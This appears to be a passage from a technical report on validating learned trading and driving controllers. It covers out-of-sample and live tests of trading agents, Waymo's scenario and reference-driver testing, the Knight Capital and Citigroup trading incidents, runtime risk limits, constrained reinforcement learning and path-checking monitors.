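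A small trial also can't show what happens when the controller handles all the firm's orders. The controller's market impact may grow, and other traders have more reason to learn its trading patterns. Firms can limit this risk by increasing the controller's share of orders in stages and measuring trading costs again at each stage.

### Results outside the training period

The published results for learned execution are encouraging but limited. Nevmyvaka and colleagues' controller cut costs in the six months after its training data ended, and Duflot and Robineau's did so in the month after its own training data ended. Both tests used recorded market data. Duflot and Robineau's test month ended less than two weeks before bitcoin lost about half its value in March 2020, so it did not include a crash, which would have been the most informative test. They also did not compare their controller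 with a properly calibrated Almgren–Chriss schedule, which would have been a harder benchmark.

The evidence on trading agents built on language models is more extensive and less favourable. These agents have an extra source of leakage, because the model may have read about the test period during training. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five such agents using GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. It compared their results in two six-month periods, in 2021 and 2024, when the market rose by almost the same amount (13.8 and 13.4 percent). In the later period, the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51 to 62 percent lower and their total returns 50 to 72 percent lower.

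Memory is a plausible explanation, since GPT-4o and two other models averaged 85 percent or more in a separate test on past prices and market events. But comparing one pair of periods can't rule out other causes, such as a change in which shares were rising, and Li and colleagues were also presenting their own method as a remedy.

Live tests avoid the memory problem. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that some language-model agents made money in real time, often more than they would have by buying and holding. One agent gained 39.7 percent on the cryptocurrency ether in one setup but lost money on bitcoin, and no model or agent was best across all assets. With so many combinations of agent, model and asset, some would do very well by luck alone. Many of the gains may also have come from owning assets that were rising anyway. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) raises this problem with using total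 return to measure skill.

Luck is especially hard to rule out when the test is short. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) reports 545 trials and 139 days of test data. The bar for the deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.26 per day, or about 4 annualized, far above the result of any strategy tested.

Gençay's follow-up ran 53 searches with two language models, and the later performance of the chosen strategies could not be distinguished from zero in any group of searches. The strategies may still have had value, because even a good strategy can take many years to produce a significant result. The expected t-statistic is roughly the true Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, so a strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of new data for it to reach 2. In five repeated searches in Gençay's earlier study, every chosen strategy made a profit of 26 to 33 percent over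 the four later years, but none passed the deflated test and all earned less than simply holding the shares. Execution controllers are easier to judge on ordinary days, because a busy desk can collect tens of thousands of orders in a year.

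## Testing a driving controller before release

Before a car drives without a human at the wheel, its developer needs evidence that serious crashes will be rare. Test driving alone can't provide it, because deaths are already so rare per mile that a fleet would have to drive an enormous distance to collect enough data. Developers also rely on staged scenarios and simulation. Waymo has published the most detailed account of such testing, in papers by its own staff. Most of the other evidence comes from academic tests in simulators.

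### How many miles would be enough

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND worked out the distance. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. If a new system had exactly that rate, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be (1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent at about 275 million miles. A developer whose cars had driven that far without a death could therefore claim, with 95 percent confidence, a rate below the human one. The general formula is

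n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

where C is the confidence level and F is the failure rate per mile. At 95 percent confidence, n is roughly 3/F. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Answering other questions takes even more driving. The table shows the miles needed for each, using the human rates per 100 million miles as benchmarks. The last row is for a system that really is 20 percent better than human drivers and a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting this.

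| Question | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rate below the benchmark, if no failure occurs? | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What is the rate, to within 20 percent? | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Is the rate 20 percent better than the human one? | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Fleets have grown since 2016. Waymo reports more than 200 million driverless miles and adds millions more each week, so it is now feasible to drive the miles needed to assess crash and injury rates. But a company accumulates driverless miles only after it decides to remove the driver. In earlier testing, a safety driver takes over before many potential crashes, so engineers have to estimate what would have happened without the takeover.

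The calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini notes in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Suppose an old version drove 200 million miles without a death, and an update introduces a fault that kills someone every 10 million miles on average. The old miles contain no evidence of the fault. They may still support confidence in whatever the update did not change, but that is hard to identify when retraining has altered weights throughout a network.

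RAND noted in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that releasing imperfect cars, rather than waiting for certainty, might improve them faster and save more lives overall, though a bad crash could turn the public against the whole industry.

### Choosing the scenarios

A scenario test puts the controller directly into a dangerous situation, skipping the uneventful driving. Waymo was already running a programme of these tests when it published *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the programme worked before driverless rides began in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The tests cover conflicts that another road user starts, such as a driver running a red light. Waymo tests sensor failures in other ways.

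Engineers begin by combining types of road user, positions, manoeuvres and road features into scenarios, such as a car pulling out of a driveway into the Waymo car's path. They drop any that can't occur in the operating domain or can't lead to a collision, then check the list against crash databases and recordings of ordinary driving. Next they add complications, such as low sun or a parked van that hides the driveway, and choose exact speeds and timings. They leave out details that are unlikely to matter, such as whether the road has three lanes or five when the Waymo car is in the lane nearest the driveway. Testing every possible appearance of every object could make the test set hundreds or thousands of times larger.

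Testing a driving controller for a new city requires new scenarios. Waymo's test cars met groups of more than 20 pedestrians 50 times as often in San Francisco as in suburban Chandler, Arizona, where its service already ran. Engineers added scenarios in which pedestrians break away from a crowd, scooter riders swerve out of a crosswalk and a person jumps from the back of a double-parked truck. Staff acted out many of these scenes on a closed track, using mannequins for the riskiest parts. Engineers then replayed the recorded sensor data in simulation, sometimes changing another vehicle's speed or position to make a collision more likely. They simulated the sensor data as well when a scene was too dangerous or impractical to stage.

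The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48 percent of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist.

### An attentive human as the standard

Some of these collisions are unavoidable, so testers need a standard for what a good driver could have prevented. Waymo uses a reference driver, a mathematical model of how a sober person who is watching the danger would respond. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) describes this driver as always attentive and never tired, which no real driver is. The model's response time depends on how suddenly the danger develops:

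response time = a + b × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the start of the surprising behaviour to the point where it is fully apparent. Waymo's researchers estimate a and b from recordings of drivers who had their eyes on the road. With illustrative values of 0.4 seconds for a and 0.6 for b, the model responds in 0.7 seconds when the ramp-up time is half a second, and in 1.6 seconds when it is two seconds. The simulation then tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result, whereas a real driver would have to pick one. For pedestrians and cyclists, Waymo lowers a, which makes the standard stricter.

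To pass, the controller must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model in each of 35 groups of similar conflicts, so good results with cars can't make up for bad ones with cyclists. It must also meet this standard across all conflicts with vehicles combined, and across all those with pedestrians and cyclists combined. A serious-injury event is a collision whose estimated risk of serious injury is at least 5 percent for crashes between vehicles, 10 percent for adult pedestrians or 1.5 percent for children. Engineers also rerun the model with faster and slower responses. If a group's failure rate barely changes, its scenarios are too easy or too hard to be informative, so the engineers add more scenarios.

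Waymo's controller met the standard, but Kusano and colleagues don't publish its scores by group. The results can't be converted into a crash rate either, because the scenarios aren't weighted by how often each occurs on the road. The results also need interpretation. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new software version collided more often than the old one because it braked early and hard where the old one had passed at close range. The engineers made no changes because they considered the new behaviour more cautious and it still met the standard.

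In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a Waymo study from the same year, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues applied the reference driver to ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler. In 16 simulated cases, the Waymo car had to take urgent action because of someone else's mistake. It avoided 12 of the collisions, and the reference driver avoided 10. The Waymo car cut the estimated risk of serious injury by 93 percent, compared with 84 percent for the reference driver. A difference of two crashes in 16 is weak evidence, although the Waymo car's injury risk was lower in every case.

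The reference driver also starts each conflict with the Waymo car's speed and position. This isolates the emergency response, which Scanlon and colleagues wanted to measure. But if the Waymo car had approached a junction too fast, the reference driver would have too, and the comparison would not have shown the mistake.

Those results describe software from 2022, and for Waymo's existing service, real crash records are now more direct evidence. Reference drivers are still useful for judging a new version before release, and regulators also use them. Under UN Regulation 157, approved in 2021 for automated lane keeping, simulations of a "skilled and attentive human driver" are used to determine which collisions were preventable. The regulation's tests reduce a manoeuvre to a few numbers. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) examines this simplification by running the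 driver models in both recorded traffic and the simplified version. The simplification could matter a good deal, because a real driver may drift towards the lane marking before cutting in, giving an attentive person an early warning that a simplified cut-in may lack.

A comparison with a careful human could also use crash statistics, rule violations or changes in traffic flow, all of which *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) mentions. A system might pass by one of these measures and fail by another.

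### Simulated traffic that reacts

Longer simulations need other road users who respond to the car. Replayed traffic can't respond, which led to some of the crashes in Lu and colleagues' study. Replay can also hide real problems. For example, a recording might show a human driver merging firmly and the car behind making room. If a new controller hesitates in the same place, the recorded car still makes room, although a real driver might have closed the gap. Closed-loop simulation can expose this problem because the simulated driver can react to the hesitation.

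Such a simulation is useful only if it resembles real driving. Before each new driverless service, Waymo repeats about 70 of its scenarios on a test track with the same software, using soft mannequins that the car can hit safely. It requires at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track. In most scenarios, the simulated car must also be level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment, so that the simulation doesn't overstate how well the car brakes. To allow for slow computing, Waymo makes each software module take about as long in simulation as it does in the slowest 5 percent of cases on the road. In about ten repeats of the whole evaluation, collision scores within groups nearly always stayed within 1.5 percentage points.

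These checks mainly test how well the simulation models the car. The mannequins used in track tests don't react to the car, so those tests provide no evidence about whether simulated people react as real ones would. Developers can compare simulated and recorded traffic on speeds, gaps and how often drivers give way, but ordinary recordings contain few of the emergencies that matter most.

Generative world models, which are networks trained to predict how a scene will look over time, can produce situations that a fleet has never recorded. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates camera and laser data. Engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout or a written description of the scene. Waymo's examples included a tornado and an encounter with an elephant.

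A video of an elephant can look convincing even if the elephant moves incorrectly or the laser reflections are wrong. Guan and colleagues list poor calibration in rare cases as a risk when planners use world models to predict the results of their actions. The same weakness would be a problem in a test tool, because engineers would use it mainly to test rare cases. Failures in generated scenes give engineers good leads to investigate, but the number of successes is little help in estimating the crash rate unless someone knows how often such scenes occur.

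### Making rare crashes common

Importance sampling is a way to estimate a crash rate from far fewer trips. Suppose a crash happens once in a million simulated trips. The relative error of an estimate is about one divided by the square root of the number of crashes observed, so an error of 10 percent requires 100 crashes, or about 100 million trips. If testers change the traffic so that one trip in 100 ends in a crash, they can get 100 crashes from 10,000 trips. They then correct for the change by multiplying each crash by a weight:

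weight = probability of the trip in ordinary traffic / probability of the trip in altered traffic

In the simplest case, every crash has the same weight, 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001. The estimated rate is 100 × 0.0001 / 10,000, which is one in a million again. In practice, the weights vary between crashes, which adds some error.

The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the testers make the wrong events more common. Suppose half the crashes involve cars cutting in and half involve pedestrians, but the altered traffic increases only the cut-ins. A run of 10,000 trips has about a 0.5 percent chance of including even one pedestrian crash, so the estimate will nearly always be about half the true rate, and the testers won't be able to tell from the results. If a pedestrian crash does occur, its weight is about 1, and it alone makes the estimate roughly 100 times too high.

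Shuo Feng and colleagues applied the idea to a real car in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in Nature in 2023. They trained simulated vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments and to drive normally otherwise. Most moments in traffic are harmless and add nothing to this training, so they removed them from the training data and joined the critical moments together. They then drove an automated car on highway and urban test tracks while feeding its software the simulated vehicles as if they were on the track. They estimated that this was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic.

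At that rate, Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. But the tests would estimate the crash rate in simulated traffic. If simulated drivers run red lights a tenth as often as real ones do, the estimated rate of those crashes will be about ten times too low, however many trips the testers run.

### Benchmark scores and actual driving

Many research papers report a much simpler test, the open-loop benchmark. The controller plans a path through a recorded scene but never drives it. Its score is usually the average distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took. Suppose the human driver steered around a parked van. One controller plans almost the same path but 40 centimetres closer to the van, and would scrape it. Another would stop safely behind the van and end up several metres from the human's path. The first controller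 gets the better score.

A controller can also score well by predicting that the car will carry on much as before, which is what makes copycat controllers fail in use. Guan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing results only between systems tested in the same way. They describe NAVSIM as a compromise because it uses real sensor recordings on a large scale but its traffic doesn't react. Bench2Drive lets the controller drive in the CARLA simulator, where its mistakes affect what happens next.

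The best-known planning results for UniAD and VAD, two influential research systems, came mainly from open-loop tests. In *ARGUS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested both in closed loop, along with an older system, TCP. When they added a monitor that could hand control to a simpler driving program, driving scores rose by an average of 150 percent, and the monitor prevented 64 percent of violations. The maximum score is 100, so at least one of the systems must have started below 40. Wang and colleagues also cite studies in which end-to-end systems committed violations even in scenarios they had been trained on.

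Fail2Drive, a benchmark that Guan and colleagues discuss, pairs familiar scenarios with slightly altered versions, and strong systems can do much worse on the altered ones. An average score over a fixed set of routes would hide this drop. Closed-loop benchmarks also have weaknesses, including artificial images and results that vary from run to run. A low score is still a good reason to keep a controller off the road, but a controller that scores well should be tested further.

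### What a proof can cover

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a requirement for every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody tested. It would be ideal for rare events, but no one has formally verified a whole learned driving policy.

The size of driving networks is one obstacle to proving their properties. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved some properties of experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had five inputs and 300 simple units that could be on or off. This allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, though the method avoids checking most of them. A driving network may have millions of units and take in several camera images.

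The requirement is also hard to write down. "Never hit a pedestrian" is clear to a person, but a proof about a network that uses camera images needs a mathematical description of every image that contains a pedestrian. Researchers can prove more limited statements, for example that a planned path changes by less than ten centimetres if no pixel changes by more than 1 percent. This covers slight camera noise in one scene, but not fog or a child stepping out from behind a car.

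A proof about driving also needs assumptions about brakes, tyres and other people. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that Scanlon and colleagues mention, gives mathematical conditions for staying out of situations where a crash becomes unavoidable. Engineers can prove properties of rules like these because the rules use distances and speeds instead of pixels. But the guarantee fails if the perception system misses a cyclist, or if the car ahead brakes harder than the rules assume.

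### Scenarios nobody listed

Waymo checked its scenario list against test drives in which a safety driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have crashed. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 such events in which another road user had started the conflict. They emphasise that the list already covered most of these events. The list drew on crash databases and years of testing, but it had no counterpart for 106 of the events, or 25 percent. Of those, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in ways the engineers hadn't anticipated.

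Waymo added scenarios for the missing events and also searches for others by running new software on data from past drives and generating difficult scenes. Testers can also use each failure to choose the next test. This finds new weaknesses, but it makes software versions harder to compare because each one faces different tests. Kusano and colleagues therefore keep a fixed set of tests for comparisons and use other methods to look for new weaknesses.

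Statisticians estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new kind as roughly the share of past events whose kind has appeared only once. If 40 of 400 events were the only ones of their kind, the next event would have about a one in ten chance of being of a new kind. The estimate applies only while the roads and the software stay much the same, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new events will be.

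## Limiting a trading controller while it runs

Training and testing can't rule out a ruinous order, so firms put separate checks between a trading controller and the exchange. Most of these runtime limits are simple written rules. Regulators' investigations of two trading accidents provide the best public evidence on how the limits fail. Evidence on how they interact with learning comes almost entirely from simulation.

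### Checks inside the firm

The simplest check is a maximum size and value for each order. Suppose a controller is selling 100,000 shares at about $50 each, and the firm rejects any order above 5,000 shares or $250,000. This stops an order with an extra zero but lets through any number of orders within the limits. The maximum has to be low enough to catch mistaken orders without blocking legitimate ones.

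A price collar rejects an order priced too far from the current market. With a 5 percent collar and a best bid of $50, the controller can't offer shares below $47.50. But a collar that follows the market gives little protection against a gradual slide. If 20 sales each push the price down by 1 percent, the price falls 18 percent in total without any order breaking the collar. A collar that is too tight blocks sales in a fast fall, when a fund may most need to sell.

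Position limits cap the firm's total holding, and loss limits stop trading once losses reach a set amount. Both can catch errors that build up over many orders, but a loss limit acts only after the money is lost, and an ordinary bad day can trigger one that is set too low. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes separate limits of this kind for programs that trade on prediction markets, where contracts pay out according to real events. Two of them cap the size of each trade and the total of all open trades. Another caps the money at stake on any one event, because five contracts on the same election may amount to one large bet.

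A message-rate throttle limits how many orders and cancellations a program can send per second. It can stop a program stuck in a loop, but not one that sends a wrong order every ten seconds. If the limit is too low, it can block cancellations in a fast market and leave orders on the book at outdated prices.

Software may resend an order after losing the confirmation, so a duplicate-order check rejects any order that repeats the details of a recent one. But execution programs deliberately split a parent order into many identical child orders, and a check strict enough to catch every real duplicate would also block this normal trading. Adding up the child orders and comparing the total with the parent order is more useful.

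Finally, a kill switch cancels the firm's resting orders and blocks new ones. It can stop almost any kind of error from growing, but it can't reverse completed trades, and it works only if a person or an automatic trigger detects the problem. A trigger that is too slow lets losses grow, but making it too sensitive leaves clients' sales unfinished.

Regulations such as the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 and the EU's MiFID II require many of these controls, but firms choose most of the thresholds. Firms also have to keep the controls separate from the controller. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), a study of options-trading agents built on language models, recommends setting position and loss limits in code that the model cannot rewrite.

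### When every order passes its own check

Suppose the firm intends to sell $5 million of one company's shares. A fault makes the controller miscount its sales, and every second it sends an order to sell 4,000 shares at $50. After a minute it has sent 60 orders, of which 20 have traded and 40 are still on the order book.

| Check | Limit | Value after one minute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each order | $250,000 | $200,000 | Pass |
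| Distance from market price | 5% | Under 1% | Pass |
| Orders per second | 10 | 1 | Pass |
| Completed trades | $5 million | $4 million | Pass |
| Completed trades plus open orders | $5 million | $12 million | Fail |

If buyers then accept the other 40 orders, the firm will have sold $12 million of shares, more than twice what it intended. A check that included open orders would have blocked the 26th order. The same problem arises when a firm's ten controllers, each with its own $1 million limit, all sell the same share, and only a limit on the firm's total would prevent it.

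### Limits at the exchange

Exchanges apply their own limits to orders that pass the firm's checks. A price band prevents trades too far from recent prices. For most large US companies' shares, the band is normally 5 percent either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the share's quoted price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. During most of the trading day, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous close also stops all US share trading for 15 minutes.

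These limits apply to everyone, so they can slow a fall that many firms are causing together and that no single firm's checks would detect. But they miss errors that lose a firm a lot of money without moving prices far. They can also miss a slow fall, because a price band moves with recent prices. A band that is too narrow interrupts trading when real news has changed a share's value, and one that is too wide pauses trading only after most of the damage is done. Traders may also rush to sell before a halt they expect.

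### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software update. Knight's order router, which split parent orders into child orders, still contained a function called Power Peg that the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting code elsewhere in the router, which left Power Peg unable to detect when a parent order was complete. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the change.

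In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error message "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

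When the market opened at 9:30, the seven updated servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders that it had already filled. Staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then started running Power Peg as well. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced millions of child orders and more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

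Knight had several limits, but none stopped the router. Its 9.5 percent price collar didn't apply to these orders because they had arrived before the market opened. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked the account to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times the limit. Senior staff could see them growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

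Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight could have detected the fault almost immediately by comparing the shares leaving the router with those in the parent orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A trader at Citigroup's London business entered a basket of shares at more than 7,000 times its intended value. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) lists what happened at each check. The trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units, each worth about $7,684. This created 349 orders with a total value of $444 billion. The trader checked the value in another box, but a price feed had failed, so the software multiplied 58 million by a default price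 of −1 and showed −58,000,000, which looked right.

A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, but most were soft blocks, and the trader overrode all of these without reading the full list. One soft block applied to any basket worth more than $100 million, but its warning didn't show what the basket was worth because price data was missing.

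The hard blocks applied to each stock separately, with limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares. They stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. The other 291 orders averaged about $670 million each, so they passed. A final window showed their total value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK."

Citigroup's trading system rejected seven more orders and sent the remaining $189 billion to an algorithm designed to spread the sales over the day. Automatic checks suspended 242 orders after they had begun trading. One of these checks was meant to suspend trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived, but it suspended only eight orders. Citigroup had raised the check's threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

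The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The trader noticed an unexpected position and cancelled the orders about 14 minutes after entering them. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1 percent of what had reached the algorithm, and it lost $48 million. The sales coincided with a sharp, brief fall in several European share indices. In 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million.

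The FCA concluded that a hard block on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and the London desk added one of $4 billion soon after the incident. That limit would stop a $444 billion basket but would still allow one of $3.9 billion, which is 67 times what the trader intended.

Neither accident involved a learned controller. Knight's staff installed hand-written code incorrectly, and Citigroup's algorithm worked as designed but was given a mistaken instruction. Similar accidents could happen with a learned controller. One server could keep running an old version of the network, and a network trained to sell a block at low cost can't detect that the block is the wrong size. The checks missing at Knight and Citigroup would work in those cases too. The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time.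 Sending deliberately wrong orders through the whole chain of systems, on a test connection, would show which ones the checks fail to stop.

### How limits affect a learned policy

If a limit is active during training, the controller may learn to work up to it. Suppose faster selling earns a higher reward, but the firm caps the controller at 10 percent of market volume. The highest-scoring policy may be to sell at exactly 10 percent. Because the controller must estimate the volume, random errors could then put it over the cap about half the time. An order at the limit would also no longer suggest a fault, so the operator would lose a useful warning sign.

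*Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (2026) describes a similar problem in software that matches buyers with sellers. A policy that barely meets a constraint under the approximations used in training tends to break it in a noisy market. The paper addresses this with an adjustable safety margin. In the example above, the policy might be trained with a cap of 9 percent when the real cap is 10.

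A controller trained without a limit can, once the limit is applied, end up in situations that did not occur in training. Suppose a controller has learned to wait for good prices and then sell 40,000 shares in the last minute. If the firm adds a cap of 5,000 shares a minute, the controller will reach the deadline with 35,000 shares unsold. A trading halt can have a similar effect because it leaves several fewer minutes to sell.

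Developers can reduce this problem by including the limits in the training simulation. For example, the execution controller in *TT-DAC-PS* (2026) can trade only a capped number of shares at each step, and it must trade any that remain at the last step. In *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the simulation ends each session by using a market order to sell any stock above a limit, at whatever prices are available in the order book, so the controller learns that ending with too much stock is expensive.

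Stopping a controller can also leave the firm with an open position, such as a market maker's unsold stock. Open positions can be costly even without a learned controller, as in an earlier Citigroup incident that the PRA also describes. In May 2018 a client wanted to transfer about 3.5 million shares to Citigroup from another bank, which required the firm to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff split and resubmitted the buy order, and Citigroup bought two million shares. Staff did not notice the rejected sell order until after the closing auction. The purchase had pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

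A firm should decide in advance whether to close a stopped controller's open positions at once, hold them, or pass them to a person or a simple hand-written program with its own limits.

### Constrained training and action filters

Constrained reinforcement learning builds a limit into the training objective. The controller learns to maximise

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − allowed cost)

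where the cost is whatever the operator wants to limit, such as losses. Training raises λ while the expected cost is too high and lowers it when there is room to spare. The designer therefore sets the limit directly and doesn't have to guess the weight of a penalty. *FinRL-DeepSeek* (2025) applies a version of this to share trading, with a constraint on the average result in the worst cases, for example the worst 5 percent.

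A constraint on an average can't replace a hard limit. Suppose a developer simulates 1,000 days and requires the average loss on the worst 50 to stay below $100,000. A policy that loses $60,000 on 49 of those 50 days and $2 million on the remaining one averages a $98,800 loss over the 50, so it meets the constraint.

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (Lejmi, 2026) replaced a penalty on holding inventory, which can teach a market maker to stop quoting, with a hard cap on inventory and a loss limit. On markets it had not trained on, the redesigned controller quoted more often and lost less than a standard one. Lejmi also changed the controller's inputs and actions, so the limits may not explain the improvement. Lejmi trained each version only once, and none made a profit on average.

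An action filter checks every trade the controller proposes and, if necessary, changes it to the nearest permitted one. Zhang (2025), in *Tail-Safe Hedging*, combined a filter with training that concentrates on the worst losses, for a controller that hedges risks linked to the S&P 500. The filter includes conditions of the form

room left after the trade ≥ (1 − α) × room left before it

where "room" is the distance to a limit and α is between 0 and 1. If the controller is 1,000 shares below its position limit and α is 0.2, the next trade must leave room for at least 800, so it can add no more than 200 shares. The trade after that can add no more than 160. The controller therefore slows down as it approaches the limit. In simulated markets, Zhang found no breaches of the hard limits as long as the filter could find a trade that met every condition.

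Sometimes no trade satisfies every rule. Suppose a price jump raises the value of a holding from $4.9 million to $6 million, above a $5 million limit. The controller would have to sell $1 million to get back to the limit, but another rule allows sales of only $500,000 per step. Conflicts like this are most likely in a crisis, and Zhang's filter gives no guarantee when they occur.

Some filters also depend on a forecast. The one in *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to limit how far a portfolio falls from its peak. It makes a cautious forecast by subtracting a multiple of the recent standard deviation from the recent average return. With an average of zero, a standard deviation of 1 percent and a multiple of 2, it would forecast a 2 percent fall. A sudden 10 percent drop could then take the portfolio past the limit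 before the controller could trade again. The paper combines the filter with a training penalty so that the filter has to correct the controller less often.

A simpler method, masking, removes forbidden actions from the controller's list of choices. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) notes that trading studies often apply the mask when the controller acts but not when training estimates the value of later actions. The controller may then learn values based on buying more when it is already at its position limit.

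Two robotics papers report further problems with filters. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a policy trained with only a filter performed much worse once the filter was off, whereas one trained with both a filter and a penalty could still reach its goal safely. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the filter never enforced a speed limit in two simulated movement tasks, although it ran throughout. A trading firm should therefore test its filter with orders it ought to block, and repeat the test whenever the controller or the limits change.

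## Limiting a driving controller while it runs

A trading firm can stop a faulty controller by blocking its orders, even if that leaves the firm with unsold stock. A car in traffic still needs a path after a check rejects the one its controller proposed, and the fallback can also cause harm. Developers publish little about the checks in their cars. The most detailed accounts come from research systems in simulation, while recall filings and accident investigations provide evidence of how checks fail on real roads.

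### Rejecting a path

A separate check takes the path the controller proposes, predicts where everything nearby will be over the next few seconds and looks for conflicts. ARGUS, a monitor that Wang and colleagues tested in simulation, looks three seconds ahead. It assumes that other vehicles keep their current acceleration and steering, and that pedestrians keep their current speed and direction. It draws a box around each of them and around the car. Predictions become less reliable further ahead, so ARGUS gradually enlarges the boxes for vehicles, up to twice their original size. If the car's box overlaps another, ARGUS treats the path as one that could lead to a collision.

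To reduce false alarms, ARGUS ignores a predicted collision that is moving further into the future. It takes control once enough of the most recent predictions contain a warning. A simpler driving program then plans a way around the obstacle and sets the speed from the gap to whatever is ahead. The learned controller regains control only after several consecutive paths it proposes pass the check. ARGUS also takes over if the car stops for no valid reason. Waiting for more warnings reduces needless takeovers, but the car keeps moving during the wait. At 15 metres per second, it travels 3.75 metres in a quarter of a second.

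ARGUS checks the car's path against a map of the scene that software builds from the car's camera images. If a cyclist is missing from the map, ARGUS will approve a path that hits the cyclist.

Waymo's cars also have a validation layer that checks every path the controller proposes. Waymo describes it as a separate, AI-based system that compares each path with physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. The system uses reinforcement learning among other techniques, so the check is partly learned. Waymo wrote earlier that the world decoder, the part of its model that generates paths, also produces signals for validating them. Waymo has not published the limits, how often the layer rejects a path, or what the car does when a path is rejected.

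The value of such a check depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the controller. Suppose a controller proposes a dangerous path once every 100,000 km and the check misses one in 100 of them. If the misses are unrelated to the controller's errors, a dangerous path gets through once every 10 million km. But if half the dangerous paths involve objects that neither the controller nor the check detects, one gets through about every 200,000 km.

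### A formula for following distance

Engineers can write some limits as formulas that anyone can inspect. The rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) are an example. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed them at the driving-technology company Mobileye. For one car following another, RSS gives the smallest gap that prevents a collision if the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can:

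d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_r) − v_f² / (2 × b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car's response time is ρ (rho), and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. The rear car can be relied on to brake at b_r or harder, while b_f is the hardest the front car might brake. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car travels while stopping. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

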